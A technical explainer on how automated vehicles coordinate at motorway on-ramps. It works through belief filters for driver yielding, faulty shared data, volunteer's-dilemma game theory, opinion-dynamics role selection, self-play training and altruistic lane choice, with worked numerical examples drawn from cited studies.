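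Other traffic also blocks the view. A truck in vehicle 3's place can hide vehicle 2 from the cars behind the truck, which must brake when the truck does. When vehicle 1 looks back, a van in the next lane can hide a car that is about to overtake it. On a three-lane motorway, a vehicle from the far lane may also be heading for the same gap as vehicle 1. Under the United Nations' lane-keeping regulation, an automated system must judge whether it is from the other vehicle's turn signal, its movement and the traffic around it. If the system cannot read turn signals in part of the relevant area, it generally may not start a lane change while a vehicle is there, unless the two vehicles' paths clearly don't conflict. Near merging lanes, it must treat a vehicle approaching from behind in the far lane as if it were already in the target lane.

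### The formal model

Researchers usually describe driving with an incomplete view as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the actions taken in it. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, define it by seven parts, $\langle S, A, T, R, Y, O, \gamma \rangle$. At each step, vehicle $i$ receives an observation $o_i$ of the true state $s$ and chooses an action $a_i$ by its policy $\pi_i$. The actions of all $N$ vehicles together produce the next state $s'$:

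$$o_i = Y_i(s), \qquad a_i = \pi_i(o_i), \qquad s' = T(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

Each vehicle tries to maximise its expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]$. In the running example, with all three vehicles automated, the parts are as follows.

| Part | Meaning | Vehicles 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Possible states of the traffic | Every vehicle's position, speed and lane, its destination and its willingness to yield |
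| $A$ | Available actions | Vehicle 1 stays or moves over; vehicle 2 speeds up, slows down or merges; vehicle 3 holds its speed or brakes |
| $T$ | How one state leads to the next | The laws of motion, and the reactions of human drivers nearby |
| $Y$, $O$ | What each vehicle observes of the state | Vehicle 1 sees vehicle 2 and part of the next lane; vehicle 2 sees vehicles 1 and 3 once the barrier ends; vehicle 3 sees vehicle 1, and vehicle 2 once the barrier ends |
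| $R$ | Reward | For example, a bonus when vehicle 2 gets through, and a penalty for a collision |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much a bonus in ten seconds counts now |

If a person drives vehicle 3, the vehicle stays in the state but is no longer one of the decision-makers. *CARGO* (2026) sets up ramp merging this way, with actions only for the connected AVs. The human driver's reactions become part of $T$, and the driver's willingness to yield is a hidden part of $s$. *CARGO* also adds costs that are separate from the reward and have their own discount factor, which makes the problem a constrained Dec-POMDP.

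The equations imply that, before the barrier ends, vehicle 3 receives the same observation whether the ramp is empty or vehicle 2 is on it. A policy that uses only the current observation must choose the same action in both cases, so vehicle 3 either brakes unnecessarily when the ramp is empty or reacts late when vehicle 2 is there. Memory can help, because if vehicle 3 saw vehicle 2 through an opening two seconds earlier, it can estimate where vehicle 2 is now.

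### Estimating whether a driver will yield

A turn signal is the clearest evidence of where a vehicle is going. It adds little on the ramp, since vehicle 2 has to merge anyway, but it can be more useful on the mainline, where a signal from vehicle 1 indicates to vehicle 2 that a space may soon open. Connected vehicles can also send each other their intentions, but a human driver in vehicle 3 has no standard signal for "I will let you in". *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes willingness to yield as something the merging AV has to estimate in the short time before its lane ends.

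*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, the 2019 study that gave simulated drivers a cooperation level $c$, also showed how to estimate it. The AV on the ramp observes the positions and speeds of up to four nearby vehicles, but not their cooperation levels. For each driver it keeps a belief $\theta$, the probability that the driver is cooperative. At every step it predicts the driver's movement twice, once with $c = 1$ and once with $c = 0$, and compares both predictions with what the driver did:

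$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{L_1\,\theta}{L_1\,\theta + L_0\,(1-\theta)}$$

$L_1$ is the likelihood of the observed movement if the driver is cooperative, and $L_0$ if not. The researchers assumed that positions and speeds vary around each prediction with standard deviations of 1 m and 1 m/s. Without this allowance, a single observation would push the belief to 0 or 1.

Suppose vehicle 2 starts with a belief of 0.3 that vehicle 3 will yield. If vehicle 3 yields, vehicle 2 expects it to brake at 2 m/s², so that it covers 24 m in the next second and ends at 23 m/s. Otherwise vehicle 3 should cover 25 m and stay at 25 m/s. Vehicle 2 then observes 24.25 m and 23.5 m/s. Leaving out a factor common to both, the likelihoods are

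$$L_1 = e^{-(0.25^2 + 0.5^2)/2} = 0.86, \qquad L_0 = e^{-(0.75^2 + 1.5^2)/2} = 0.25$$

The belief doubles to 0.60. A second more of the same braking raises it to 0.84, and a third second raises it to 0.95. If vehicle 3 had held its speed for the first second instead, the belief would have fallen to 0.03.

The filter treats cooperation as all or nothing, although the simulated drivers had levels anywhere between 0 and 1. This could matter on a motorway. If vehicle 2 has watched for three seconds when a driver with $c = 0.8$ starts to yield, 70 m before the merge point, its belief that the driver is cooperative will have fallen to about 1 in 4,000. Even if the driver then brakes exactly as a cooperative one would, the belief takes three more seconds to climb back to 0.3, but vehicle 2 reaches the merge point in 2.8 seconds.

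The filter worked well in the study's own tests, which simulated traffic moving at about 5 m/s with some gaps below 2 m. In 1,000 simulated merges, a learned policy without information about cooperation collided in about 2% of cases. A policy that received the filter's belief collided in about 0.6%, roughly the same as one that received the true cooperation levels. The researchers also tested planners that made a fixed assumption about every driver. The planner that assumed everyone would cooperate was the fastest method but had many collisions. The one that assumed nobody would cooperate was the slowest and most often failed to merge within 50 seconds. The test favoured the filter because the simulated drivers followed the same rule that it used for its predictions. The researchers thought the learned policies would need a separate safety mechanism before anyone used them on a road.

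Later work allows for more kinds of driver. In *Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario Leveraging Social Psychology*, Li, Liu and colleagues estimate how much a driver cares about others and what the driver wants: a safe distance, a short journey or little effort. Their filter weighs 22 combinations. In one simulation, a vehicle in the position of vehicle 1 moved to the inner lane to get more room ahead. The AV on the ramp recognised what the driver wanted, accelerated past the vehicle in the position of vehicle 3 and merged into the free space. An older controller, which estimated only whether each driver would lead or follow, gave the lane changer a 50% probability of each. The AV using that controller slowed down and began to merge later, behind the vehicle that the other AV had passed.

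Li and colleagues also placed their AV in 75 merges from recordings of a German motorway, and it completed all of them without a collision. However, the recorded drivers could not react to the AV, and they had already made whatever room the original merging vehicle needed. The result shows that the AV could find workable gaps in real traffic, but it is weak evidence of how well the AV would handle a driver who responds to it.

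A vehicle can also act to learn about other drivers. In a ramp merge from *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the AV accelerates briefly after 0.6 seconds to see how the other vehicle responds. The other vehicle yields, so the AV infers that its driver is cautious and merges ahead. Controllers that do not probe stay uncertain about the driver and merge behind. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) uses small probes in a lane merge to tell aggressive, neutral and cooperative drivers apart. It also uses them to influence drivers, who may give way if they read a probe as a commitment to go first. An AV that probes therefore learns how the driver responds to pressure, which may differ from what the driver would have done unprompted.

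Sometimes a much simpler estimate is enough. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), the AV computes the other vehicle's speed from its change of position over a short window and checks whether that speed is above a threshold. The AV merged safely in all 100 trials in each setting, though with only one other vehicle and a single lane. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) reports no collisions in 20 simulated ramp merges, compared with collision rates of 10% and 25% for two other planners. The difference from the better of the two could be luck, because a planner that crashes in 10% of merges has a 12% chance of completing 20 without a crash.

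A vehicle also needs to allow for the chance that its prediction is wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty by how evenly the predicted probabilities are spread over a driver's possible actions, and give nearby drivers more weight. During training, the AV considers a wider range of possible behaviour when the predictions are less certain, and values its situation by the worst case in that range. They tested this on simulated roads with two to four lanes rather than at merges. AVs that used predictions but ignored the uncertainty drove faster, but fewer of them arrived safely. Among mostly aggressive drivers, the AVs that allowed for uncertainty took longer to finish, at 20.9 time steps compared with 18.2 for a standard learning method.

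### Shared data and faulty data

Another vehicle or a roadside camera can send vehicle 3 what it cannot see. If a camera shows it the last 100 m of ramp behind the barrier, vehicle 3 gains 4 seconds at 25 m/s, so it has 12 seconds instead of 8, enough for the full slowdown. A roadside unit can also send a summary, such as the number of vehicles and their average speed in each zone of the road. Vehicle 1 could learn from this that the next lane is filling up several hundred metres ahead, but the summary would not show whether there is a gap beside vehicle 1 now. Neither kind of data shows whether a human driver will yield.

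Shared data arrives late. If a vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, a position that is 0.2 seconds old is 5 m behind the vehicle's true position. The receiver can correct for this if the message includes the time and speed. Even if the vehicle has begun to brake at 2 m/s² since then, the corrected position is off by only 4 cm. After one second, the same correction is wrong by 1 m in position and 2 m/s in speed, as much as the difference between yielding and not yielding in the example above.

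Shi and colleagues studied what happens when the data is wrong. They simulated four connected AVs where a ramp joins a single-lane mainline. Each observed up to four neighbours, and at times one vehicle received a false position and speed for one of its neighbours. Some errors were random, and others came from a second neural network trained to choose the most harmful ones. In one case this network made a vehicle appear further ahead and faster than it was, and the vehicle behind ran into it two time steps later. In another it made a vehicle appear closer and slower, so the vehicle behind braked and two others had to brake as well.

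To protect the AVs, the researchers gave them a network with a memory of earlier observations. It estimates the probability that each neighbour's data is false and reconstructs the likely true values. It relies on the fact that real vehicles move smoothly and cannot jump several metres. The researchers then trained AVs with and without this network in the presence of the harmful errors. The unprotected AVs collided in 22.9% of runs and the protected ones in 12.5%. Unprotected AVs that trained and drove without any errors had a similar rate, 11.3%. These rates are all high because the researchers deliberately made the task hard, with strict minimum distances, random starting speeds and vehicles that accelerate differently.

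The protection is less complete than the comparison with 11.3% suggests. The best policy with protection, from six training runs, collided in 2.4% of runs when its data was correct but in 10.4% with random errors, which was still much better than the 19.6% of the best policy without protection. The network detected 96% of the false observations, raised very few false alarms, and cut the average position error from 9.1 m to 3.4 m. In the running example, vehicle 2 has 12.5 m on either side, so an error of 9.1 m could make the space on one side look almost gone. The remaining error of 3.4 m is still more than half a car's length.

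Gradual errors were harder to detect than sudden ones. The network detected a 6 m jump immediately, but when the false position drifted by 1 m per time step, it flagged the error only once it reached 4 m. The simulated faults never removed a real vehicle or added a false one, because the researchers considered a vehicle's presence and lane difficult to falsify. But a blocked line of sight does hide vehicles, and if a vehicle has been behind a barrier all along, the network has no earlier observations from which to reconstruct it.

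## Which vehicle should make the room

Even if vehicles 1 and 3 both detect vehicle 2 early enough, neither has information about what the other will do. Suppose every vehicle is designed to help the merge succeed, rather than only to serve its own journey. Either vehicle 1 or vehicle 3 can make enough room alone. If both act, they open a gap of 100 m when 65 m would be enough, and they may delay traffic in two lanes. If each relies on the other to act, vehicle 2 reaches the end of its lane without merging.

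### The two-helper game

Let a successful merge be worth 4 and each act of help cost 1. The vehicles share the result:

| | Vehicle 3 slows down | Vehicle 3 holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 moves over | 2 | 3 |
| Vehicle 1 stays in its lane | 3 | 0 |

A central computer would pick one helper and get 3. Two identical vehicles with nothing to tell them apart cannot do this, because whatever their program selects, both of them do. The best they can manage is to choose independently at random. If each helps with probability $p$, the average value is

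$$V(p) = 4\left[1 - (1-p)^2\right] - 2p = 6p - 4p^2$$

The average value is highest at $p = 0.75$, where it is 2.25, only slightly better than the 2 the vehicles would get if both always helped. Both vehicles then help 56% of the time, exactly one helps 38% of the time, and neither helps 6% of the time, in which case the merge fails.

The same probability comes out of the volunteer's dilemma, a game that Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, used to study why groups of people fail to act. Applying it to merging is only an illustration. Each of $n$ players receives a benefit $b$ if at least one of them volunteers, and every volunteer pays a cost $c$. If all players volunteer with the same probability $p$ and none can gain by changing it, each must do equally well by volunteering and by leaving it to the others:

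$$b - c = b\left[1 - (1-p)^{n-1}\right], \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

With $b = 4$ and $c = 1$, this gives 0.75 for two players. Each of Diekmann's players maximises their own payoff, whereas the vehicles share one payoff, but in both cases helping is worthwhile if 4 times the probability that nobody else helps is more than 1.

With a third possible helper, the best probability drops to 0.5, the average value drops to 2.0, and nobody helps in 12.5% of merges. With four, the average value is 1.89 and nobody helps in 16% of merges. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) note in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* that, in theory, the chance of having no volunteer keeps rising as the group grows. In this example it approaches 25%.

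People don't follow the theory closely. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people choose once whether to volunteer, with a benefit of 10 euros and a cost of 5 or 8. In groups of three with the lower cost, 31% volunteered, almost exactly as predicted, and a third of the groups had no volunteer. In larger groups, people mostly volunteered more often than predicted, and every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. An AV would have this tendency only if a designer or a training process gave it that tendency.

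Neither vehicle can improve on 2.25 by changing its own probability. If vehicle 3 helps 75% of the time, the average is 2.25 whether vehicle 1 helps or not. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, proved that when identical players share a payoff and use the best common strategy, none of them can improve the result by changing strategy alone. In their example, two identical taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. If each taxi tosses a coin to choose a group, they complete 1.5 trips on average, instead of the 2 they would complete by choosing different groups.

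They also proved, for a broad class of such games, that an optimum that relies on random choice is unstable if the players change in different directions. If vehicle 1 raises its probability by $\delta$ and vehicle 3 lowers its own by $\delta$, the average value becomes $2.25 + 4\delta^2$. The average therefore rises whichever vehicle becomes more likely to help, as long as their probabilities move in opposite directions.

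### Rules based on position

Under the simplest rule, vehicle 3 makes room because it is behind. Vehicles 1 and 3 can easily tell which of them is behind, so measurement errors hardly matter. But vehicle 3 may not make room, either because a barrier hides vehicle 2 from it or because its human driver does not intend to yield. Vehicle 1 then stays in its lane, as the rule requires, and the merge fails. If vehicle 3 makes room in a share $s$ of merges, the rule is worth $3s$, so it beats random choice only if $s$ is above 75%.

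A more flexible rule gives the job to whichever vehicle is closer to vehicle 2. In the running example, vehicle 2 is 12.5 m from both, so small measurement errors decide what each vehicle does. If the errors are independent, both vehicles help in 25% of cases and neither helps in another 25%. The average value is then 2.0, lower than for random choice. The problem shrinks quickly as the difference between the two distances grows. If each vehicle locates vehicle 2 with a standard deviation of 1 m, the average value is 2.47 when vehicle 2 is 1 m forward of the middle and 2.91 when it is 2 m forward.

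*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* tested a rule of this kind on two simulated vehicles that meet in a narrow corridor, where one must pull into a side lane to let the other through. When both vehicles gave priority to whichever was closer to the conflict area, they succeeded in 76% of 100 runs. They failed when they were almost equally close and noise and delay made them disagree about which was closer. When one vehicle used the rule and the other always took the same role, they succeeded in only 48% to 65% of runs.

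Two vehicles with fixed but incompatible roles failed every time. This could happen on a motorway if manufacturers chose different conventions. Suppose vehicle 1, in front, follows the rule that the rear vehicle slows down, and vehicle 3, behind, follows the rule that the front vehicle moves over. Each rule is sensible, but neither vehicle makes room. If they swapped software, both vehicles would make room.

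Another common rule is based on order of arrival. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), vehicles queue in the order they enter the merging area, and the merging AV considers only its neighbours in that queue. This reduces a game among many vehicles to one between two, but each still has its own probability of yielding.

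### Acting first and being seen

Vehicle 3 could start braking, and vehicle 1 could then detect that it no longer needs to move. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* describes a simulated two-lane roundabout where this arrangement prevented two lane-changing vehicles from waiting for each other. The survey also lists a method that makes the merging AV the leader, and notes that it needs a reliable model of how the follower will respond.

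The arrangement fails if vehicles 1 and 3 both lead. A vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² has slowed by only 1 m/s after half a second, so another vehicle may need about a second to recognise what it is doing. If vehicles 1 and 3 start to help within that second, both are committed before either detects that the other is helping. If both then give up, vehicle 2 has no helper, and both may start again at the same time.

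Vehicles 2 and 3 have a similar problem deciding which goes first. Koh, Kumar and Goh (2024) point out in *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* that the two-player volunteer's dilemma is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and one has to turn aside. At a merge, the vehicles may collide if neither yields. Suppose the payoff when neither yields is −100 instead of 0 and the other payoffs stay the same. If both vehicles use the same probability of yielding, the best value rises from 0.75 to 0.99, so identical cautious vehicles will both yield 98% of the time.

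Suppose vehicle 2 is level with vehicle 3 at 25 m/s and each brakes at 1 m/s² to let the other go ahead. They stay level. After 10 seconds, they have covered the full 200 m of the acceleration lane and slowed to 15 m/s, and vehicle 2 still has no gap to merge into. Choosing again at random would seldom prevent this. If each vehicle yields with probability 0.99 and chooses again every second, there is an 82% chance that both yield ten times in a row.

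AVs on real roads have had trouble of this kind at low speed. *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites news reports of driverless Waymo cars honking at one another as they tried to arrange themselves in a car park, and of several Cruise cars that blocked traffic by stopping at the same intersection. Vehicle 2 has only a few seconds, so it can't wait for someone to sort things out, as a car in a car park can.

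Estimating the other vehicle's goals does not always help, because that vehicle is estimating too. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* (2025) simulated two AVs that had five seconds to merge, neither of which was told how aggressive the other was. When each treated the other as fully informed, their estimates were wrong and they collided. The less aggressive vehicle yielded when both accounted for each other's learning, though slightly later than it would have with full information.

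Human drivers often decide who goes first by position. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, had nine pairs of people drive towards a point where two lanes became one. Neither driver had the right of way, and they could not see or hear each other. The researchers varied the starting positions and speeds so that one driver would usually arrive up to 4 m ahead if neither reacted. In five of the ten uneven set-ups, the same side went first in every trial without a collision. When the drivers were exactly level, each side went first about half the time, and the pairs took longest to get off a collision course. They also collided most often in this set-up, in 5 of 90 trials, but the other set-ups had 1 to 4 collisions each, so the difference could be chance.

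The drivers picked an acceleration, held it for a while and then reconsidered. An AV that treats every small change in speed as a new decision may therefore misinterpret a human driver who has not yet made one.

### Waiting times

Each vehicle could instead wait and help only if the other has not started. The waits must differ, because two identical vehicles with the same timer would act at the same moment. Suppose vehicle 3 has 12 seconds before the merge, as in the earlier example with a roadside camera, and needs 9.5 seconds to slow down, which leaves 2.5 seconds for waiting. If both vehicles choose a random wait of up to 2.5 seconds and take 1 second to recognise that the other has started, both will help in 64% of merges. The average value is 2.36, a little better than 2.25, and at least one vehicle always helps. With waits of up to 10 seconds, both would help in 19% of merges, but the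 slowdown would often begin too late.

A designer could also stagger the waits, since a lane change makes room faster than a slowdown. Vehicle 3 would start braking within 2.5 seconds if it could. Vehicle 1 would wait one more second and, if vehicle 3 had not started braking, signal a lane change. After signalling for 3 seconds, vehicle 1 would begin to cross the line with 5.5 seconds left. Vehicle 2 needs about 6 seconds to move up into the vacated place, so it would have to start when it detects the turn signal. The lane change would be a backup for vehicle 3's braking, provided that the next lane still had room by then.

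People who can wait for someone else to volunteer tend to wait too long. In an experiment Kopányi-Peuker describes, groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but about two-thirds of those did so only in the last moments. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave people 30 seconds to volunteer a small sum for an unlucky member of their group. They estimated that 15% to 36% wanted to be the one to help, and so volunteered immediately, while another 15% to 38% would help only if nobody else did. Both shares varied with the cost and with whether others would learn who had paid. A vehicle that makes room only as a last resort is of little use to vehicle 2 if it detects too late that no other vehicle will act.

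### Differences in what each vehicle observes

Vehicles with the same policy still act differently if they observe different things. For example, vehicle 1 sees the merging vehicle behind it, while vehicle 3 sees it ahead. A shared policy can use that difference to assign the roles. Exact ties should be less common on a motorway than in a car park.

A difference between the vehicles settles which one should make room only if both know about it. Suppose the burden of helping is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and each vehicle knows only its own. Each does best to help when its burden is below about 1.05, which happens 74% of the time. The vehicles no longer choose at random, but each one's choice still looks random to the other, and merges fail slightly more often than before (6.9% compared with 6.3%). Vehicle 1 may know that the next lane is clear and that it can move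 over easily, but vehicle 3 cannot rely on this unless it can see that lane too or receives a message.

Blocked views cause a similar problem. If a barrier hides vehicle 2 from vehicle 3, vehicle 1 may wrongly expect vehicle 3 to make room. With the payoffs above, vehicle 1 should rely on vehicle 3 only if it estimates at least a 75% chance that vehicle 3 will make room. A map that shows the barrier would let vehicle 1 infer that vehicle 3 probably cannot see the ramp.

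### Letting a small difference decide

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* presents a way to turn a very small difference into opposite roles. Its ramp case has one merging AV and one mainline vehicle in a single lane, like vehicles 2 and 3. The two vehicles in the case do not communicate, and either may go first.

The AV begins by working out which pairs of speeds are safe. If vehicle 2 is at distance $x_2$ from the merge point and drives at $v_2$, it arrives after $t_2 = x_2/v_2$ seconds, and likewise for vehicle 3. With a required distance $d_{\text{safe}}$ between them at the merge point, a pair of speeds is acceptable if

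$$v_2\,(t_3 - t_2) \geq d_{\text{safe}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad v_3\,(t_2 - t_3) \geq d_{\text{safe}}$$

The first condition lets vehicle 2 go ahead, and the second lets vehicle 3. Suppose both vehicles are 200 m away, can drive at 20 to 30 m/s and need 20 m between their fronts. If both drive at 25 m/s, they arrive together and neither condition holds.

The method then divides each vehicle's speeds into a slow half and a fast half, here at 25 m/s. If vehicle 3's speed is in the slow half, vehicle 2 can safely go first at 27.5 m/s or more. If it is in the fast half, vehicle 2 can safely follow at 22.7 m/s or less. Vehicle 2 therefore only has to estimate which half vehicle 3's speed is in, using vehicle 3's recent movement.

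Vehicle 2 does not switch roles directly on this estimate. It keeps a number $z_2$, called its opinion, which is positive when it leans towards going first and negative when it leans towards yielding. The opinion changes over time according to

$$\frac{dz_2}{dt} = -d\,z_2 + \rho \tanh\!\big(\kappa\,(z_2 - \hat{z}_3)\big)$$

where $\hat{z}_3$ is its estimate of vehicle 3's opinion. The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero at a rate $d$. The second pushes it away from vehicle 3's opinion and reinforces whatever leaning vehicle 2 already has. The function tanh keeps this push within limits, $\kappa$ sets its sensitivity, and $\rho$ represents how much attention the vehicle pays to the conflict.

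If vehicle 3 uses the same rule and both estimates are accurate, the difference between their opinions, $w = z_2 - z_3$, at first follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = (2\kappa\rho - d)\,w$$

When $\rho$ is below $d/2\kappa$, the difference dies away and both remain undecided. Above that value, the difference grows exponentially until one opinion is positive and the other negative. In an introductory example with two robots, all three constants are 3, and a small difference grows a thousandfold in less than half a unit of time. Two vehicles with exactly equal opinions would stay undecided, but in practice noise is enough to separate them.

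Finally, vehicle 2 takes the safe speed for its role that is closest to its preferred speed. In the example, this is 27.5 m/s if it goes first and 22.7 m/s if it yields. Its movement then shows vehicle 3 which role it has taken.

The AV merged safely in all 100 trials in each of two simulated settings. In one, the mainline vehicle held a random fixed speed. In the other, it used the same strategy as the AV, with a random preference for going first or yielding. The AV took the opposite role each time. It also adapted to a vehicle that kept switching between high and low speeds. However, 100 trials without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The simulated vehicles could also change speed instantly, which makes it much easier to correct a late decision.

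In the corridor, the strategy succeeded in all 100 runs of every pairing, including pairings with fixed roles and with the closer-vehicle-first rule. A brief misreading of the other vehicle disturbed the opinions but did not change where they settled.

Related work applies the same equation to aircraft and racing cars. In *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution* (2025), two aircraft choose a side on which to pass each other, and their attention rises as they come closer to blocking each other's way. In *Think Deep and Fast* (2024), Hu, Fisac and colleagues learned the equation's parameters from expert demonstrations of car racing. In simulated races, their method was safer and better at overtaking than an earlier method that also learned from data.

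The guarantee covers two vehicles choosing between two options. Vehicles 1 and 3 could in principle use the same equation to decide which of them helps vehicle 2, but the researchers did not test this. With three possible helpers, the opinions may no longer settle on complementary roles. The vehicles must also agree on which outcomes are acceptable and what role each movement indicates, so the method still depends on a shared convention, though a looser one than a fixed order.

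### Learning the roles by self-play

A computer can also find a convention through self-play, in which the policies being trained control vehicles that drive among one another. *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained merging vehicles this way in two scenes. The first had one vehicle on the ramp and two on the mainline, as in the running example, and the second had two on the ramp and at least two on the mainline. The merging vehicles observed their neighbours' distances and closing speeds and controlled only their own acceleration. The reward was positive for a successful merge and strongly negative for a collision, with a small penalty for speeding up or slowing down.

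During training, each mainline vehicle in the first scene drove at a constant speed, accelerated at random or used its own learned policy. This variety matters because a merging vehicle trained only in cooperative traffic may learn to rely on every driver making room. Earlier work on two vehicles had shown that no fully decentralised controller can rule out collisions without some form of coordination. The trained vehicles nevertheless performed nearly as well as an idealised controller when the gaps were reasonably long, but they had more difficulty when the initial gap was only as long as the merging vehicle.

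During training, performance peaked and then declined, and in the larger scene the policies eventually settled on always accelerating or always braking as hard as possible. The researchers therefore had to test saved versions at intervals and keep the best one. Mainline vehicles could not change lanes, so the study does not show whether self-play would teach vehicle 1 to move over.

*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) used a harder scene, a "zipper" merge modelled on a real road, where some vehicles try to join a lane while others try to leave. Its vehicles could steer and signal as well as change speed. Training repeatedly mixed earlier versions of the policy with vehicles that followed written rules. The share of successful merges rose from 63% to 98%, and the vehicles learned to yield, overtake and use their turn signals.

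No study has compared self-play with the opinion-based strategy, and their success rates come from different tasks. Self-play handles more vehicles and a wider range of manoeuvres, but it offers no guarantee. Its vehicles also learn how to divide roles during training, so they may clash with vehicles that learned a different convention, like the two vehicles with incompatible roles in the corridor. Training against a varied population reduces this risk to the extent that that population resembles the traffic the vehicles will meet. Vehicles using the opinion-based strategy settle their roles only when they meet, so it is better suited to an unfamiliar partner, but so far it handles only one partner at a time.

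## Why a vehicle should help at its own cost

In the two-helper game, vehicles 1 and 3 both benefited when vehicle 2 merged. On a real road, slowing down delays vehicle 3 by about 1.4 seconds, while vehicle 2 gets the benefit. If vehicle 3 optimises only its own journey, it will hold its speed.

Self-interest on the road can leave every driver worse off. *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers* (Simão and Wardil, 2020) compares simulated drivers who overtake whenever they can with drivers who never do. At the density where flow is highest when no one overtakes, the paper's formulas give a flow 30% lower if everyone overtakes. The loss comes from the sharp braking when an overtaking car returns to its lane.

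### Staying in the lane or bypassing the merge

In *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions*, Li, Brown and Horowitz (2021) modelled the choice that vehicle 1 faces. On a two-lane mainline, a vehicle in the lane nearest the ramp can stay there and meet the ramp traffic, or bypass it by moving to the other lane. The model describes average flows and leaves out individual gaps.

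Let $x_s$ be the share of the nearest lane's vehicles that stay and $x_b$ the share that bypass, so that $x_s + x_b = 1$. The traffic around them consists of a share $n_0$ on the ramp and a share $n_2$ already in the next lane. The delays for staying and bypassing are

$$J_s = c_1\mu\,(x_s + n_0) + m_1 x_s n_0, \qquad J_b = c_2\,(\gamma x_b + n_2) + m_2 x_b n_2$$

The first term in each formula grows with the traffic in the lane. The second represents merging and grows with the product of the two flows that have to mix. The constants differ from ramp to ramp, so an engineer must fit them to each one. In one example, 37% of the surrounding traffic is on the ramp, and the delays are $J_s = 10.28\,x_s + 0.89$ and $J_b = 9.23\,x_b + 0.63$, in arbitrary units.

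Selfish drivers choose whichever option is quicker for them. As more of them bypass, the next lane fills up and the nearest lane empties, until neither option is quicker. Traffic engineers call this state a Wardrop equilibrium. Here, 54% of the vehicles bypass and every vehicle from the nearest lane has a delay of 5.6.

The equilibrium does not minimise total delay because each driver ignores the delay they cause others. At equilibrium, one more vehicle that stays adds 8.5 units of delay for other vehicles, many of them on the ramp, whereas one more that bypasses adds 6.0. Total delay is lowest when 60% bypass.

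| | Selfish choices | Lowest total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Share that bypasses | 54% | 60% |
| Delay of vehicles that stay | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Delay of vehicles that bypass | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Delay of ramp vehicles | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Delay of vehicles already in the next lane | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Total, weighted by share | 8.65 | 8.56 |

The total falls by only 1%, but its distribution among vehicles changes much more. Ramp vehicles save 12%, while vehicles that bypass have 25% more delay than those that stay. The total also weights the nearest lane as heavily as the ramp and the next lane combined, regardless of how many vehicles each carries, so different weights could eliminate a small gain.

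### How many altruists it takes

Li, Brown and Horowitz then made some of the vehicles altruistic. An altruistic vehicle still decides for itself, but it minimises a mixture of its own delay and the delay it adds to the whole system:

$$\tilde{J} = (1-\beta)\,J + \beta\,\frac{\partial J_{\text{soc}}}{\partial x}$$

$J_{\text{soc}}$ is the total delay, and $x$ is the share of vehicles that make the same choice. At $\beta = 0$ the vehicle is selfish, and at $\beta = 1$ it counts every vehicle's delay in full.

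Suppose 30% of the vehicles are altruistic and all of them bypass. The nearest lane becomes quicker, so some selfish drivers who would have bypassed now stay. The share that bypasses returns to 54%, made up of 30% altruists and 24% selfish drivers. Both options still take equally long, so the altruists lose no time by bypassing, but total delay is unchanged.

Altruism reduces the total only when more than 54% of the lane is altruistic, because 54% would have bypassed anyway. Beyond that point, no selfish bypassers remain to switch back. With $\beta = 1$, the total reaches its minimum once 60% are altruistic. If there are enough altruists, a weaker concern for others ($\beta = 0.5$) leads 58% to bypass, which achieves almost 90% of the possible saving.

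A vehicle can measure its own delay fairly easily, but it has to estimate the delay it causes others. If its estimates are between one and four times the true value, the weight that minimises the worst case in this example is $\beta = 0.5$. In general, this weight is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two error limits. A different formula applies at some other ramps, because even if every vehicle bypassed there, the result would be no worse than the one the largest errors would produce.

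The same threshold effect appears on more complicated roads. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a weaving section, where an entry ramp and an exit ramp are so close together that entering and leaving vehicles cross paths. A central authority tells the AVs whether to stay or bypass, and human drivers respond selfishly. As the AV share rises, total delay stays level over wide ranges and falls only when the share passes critical values.

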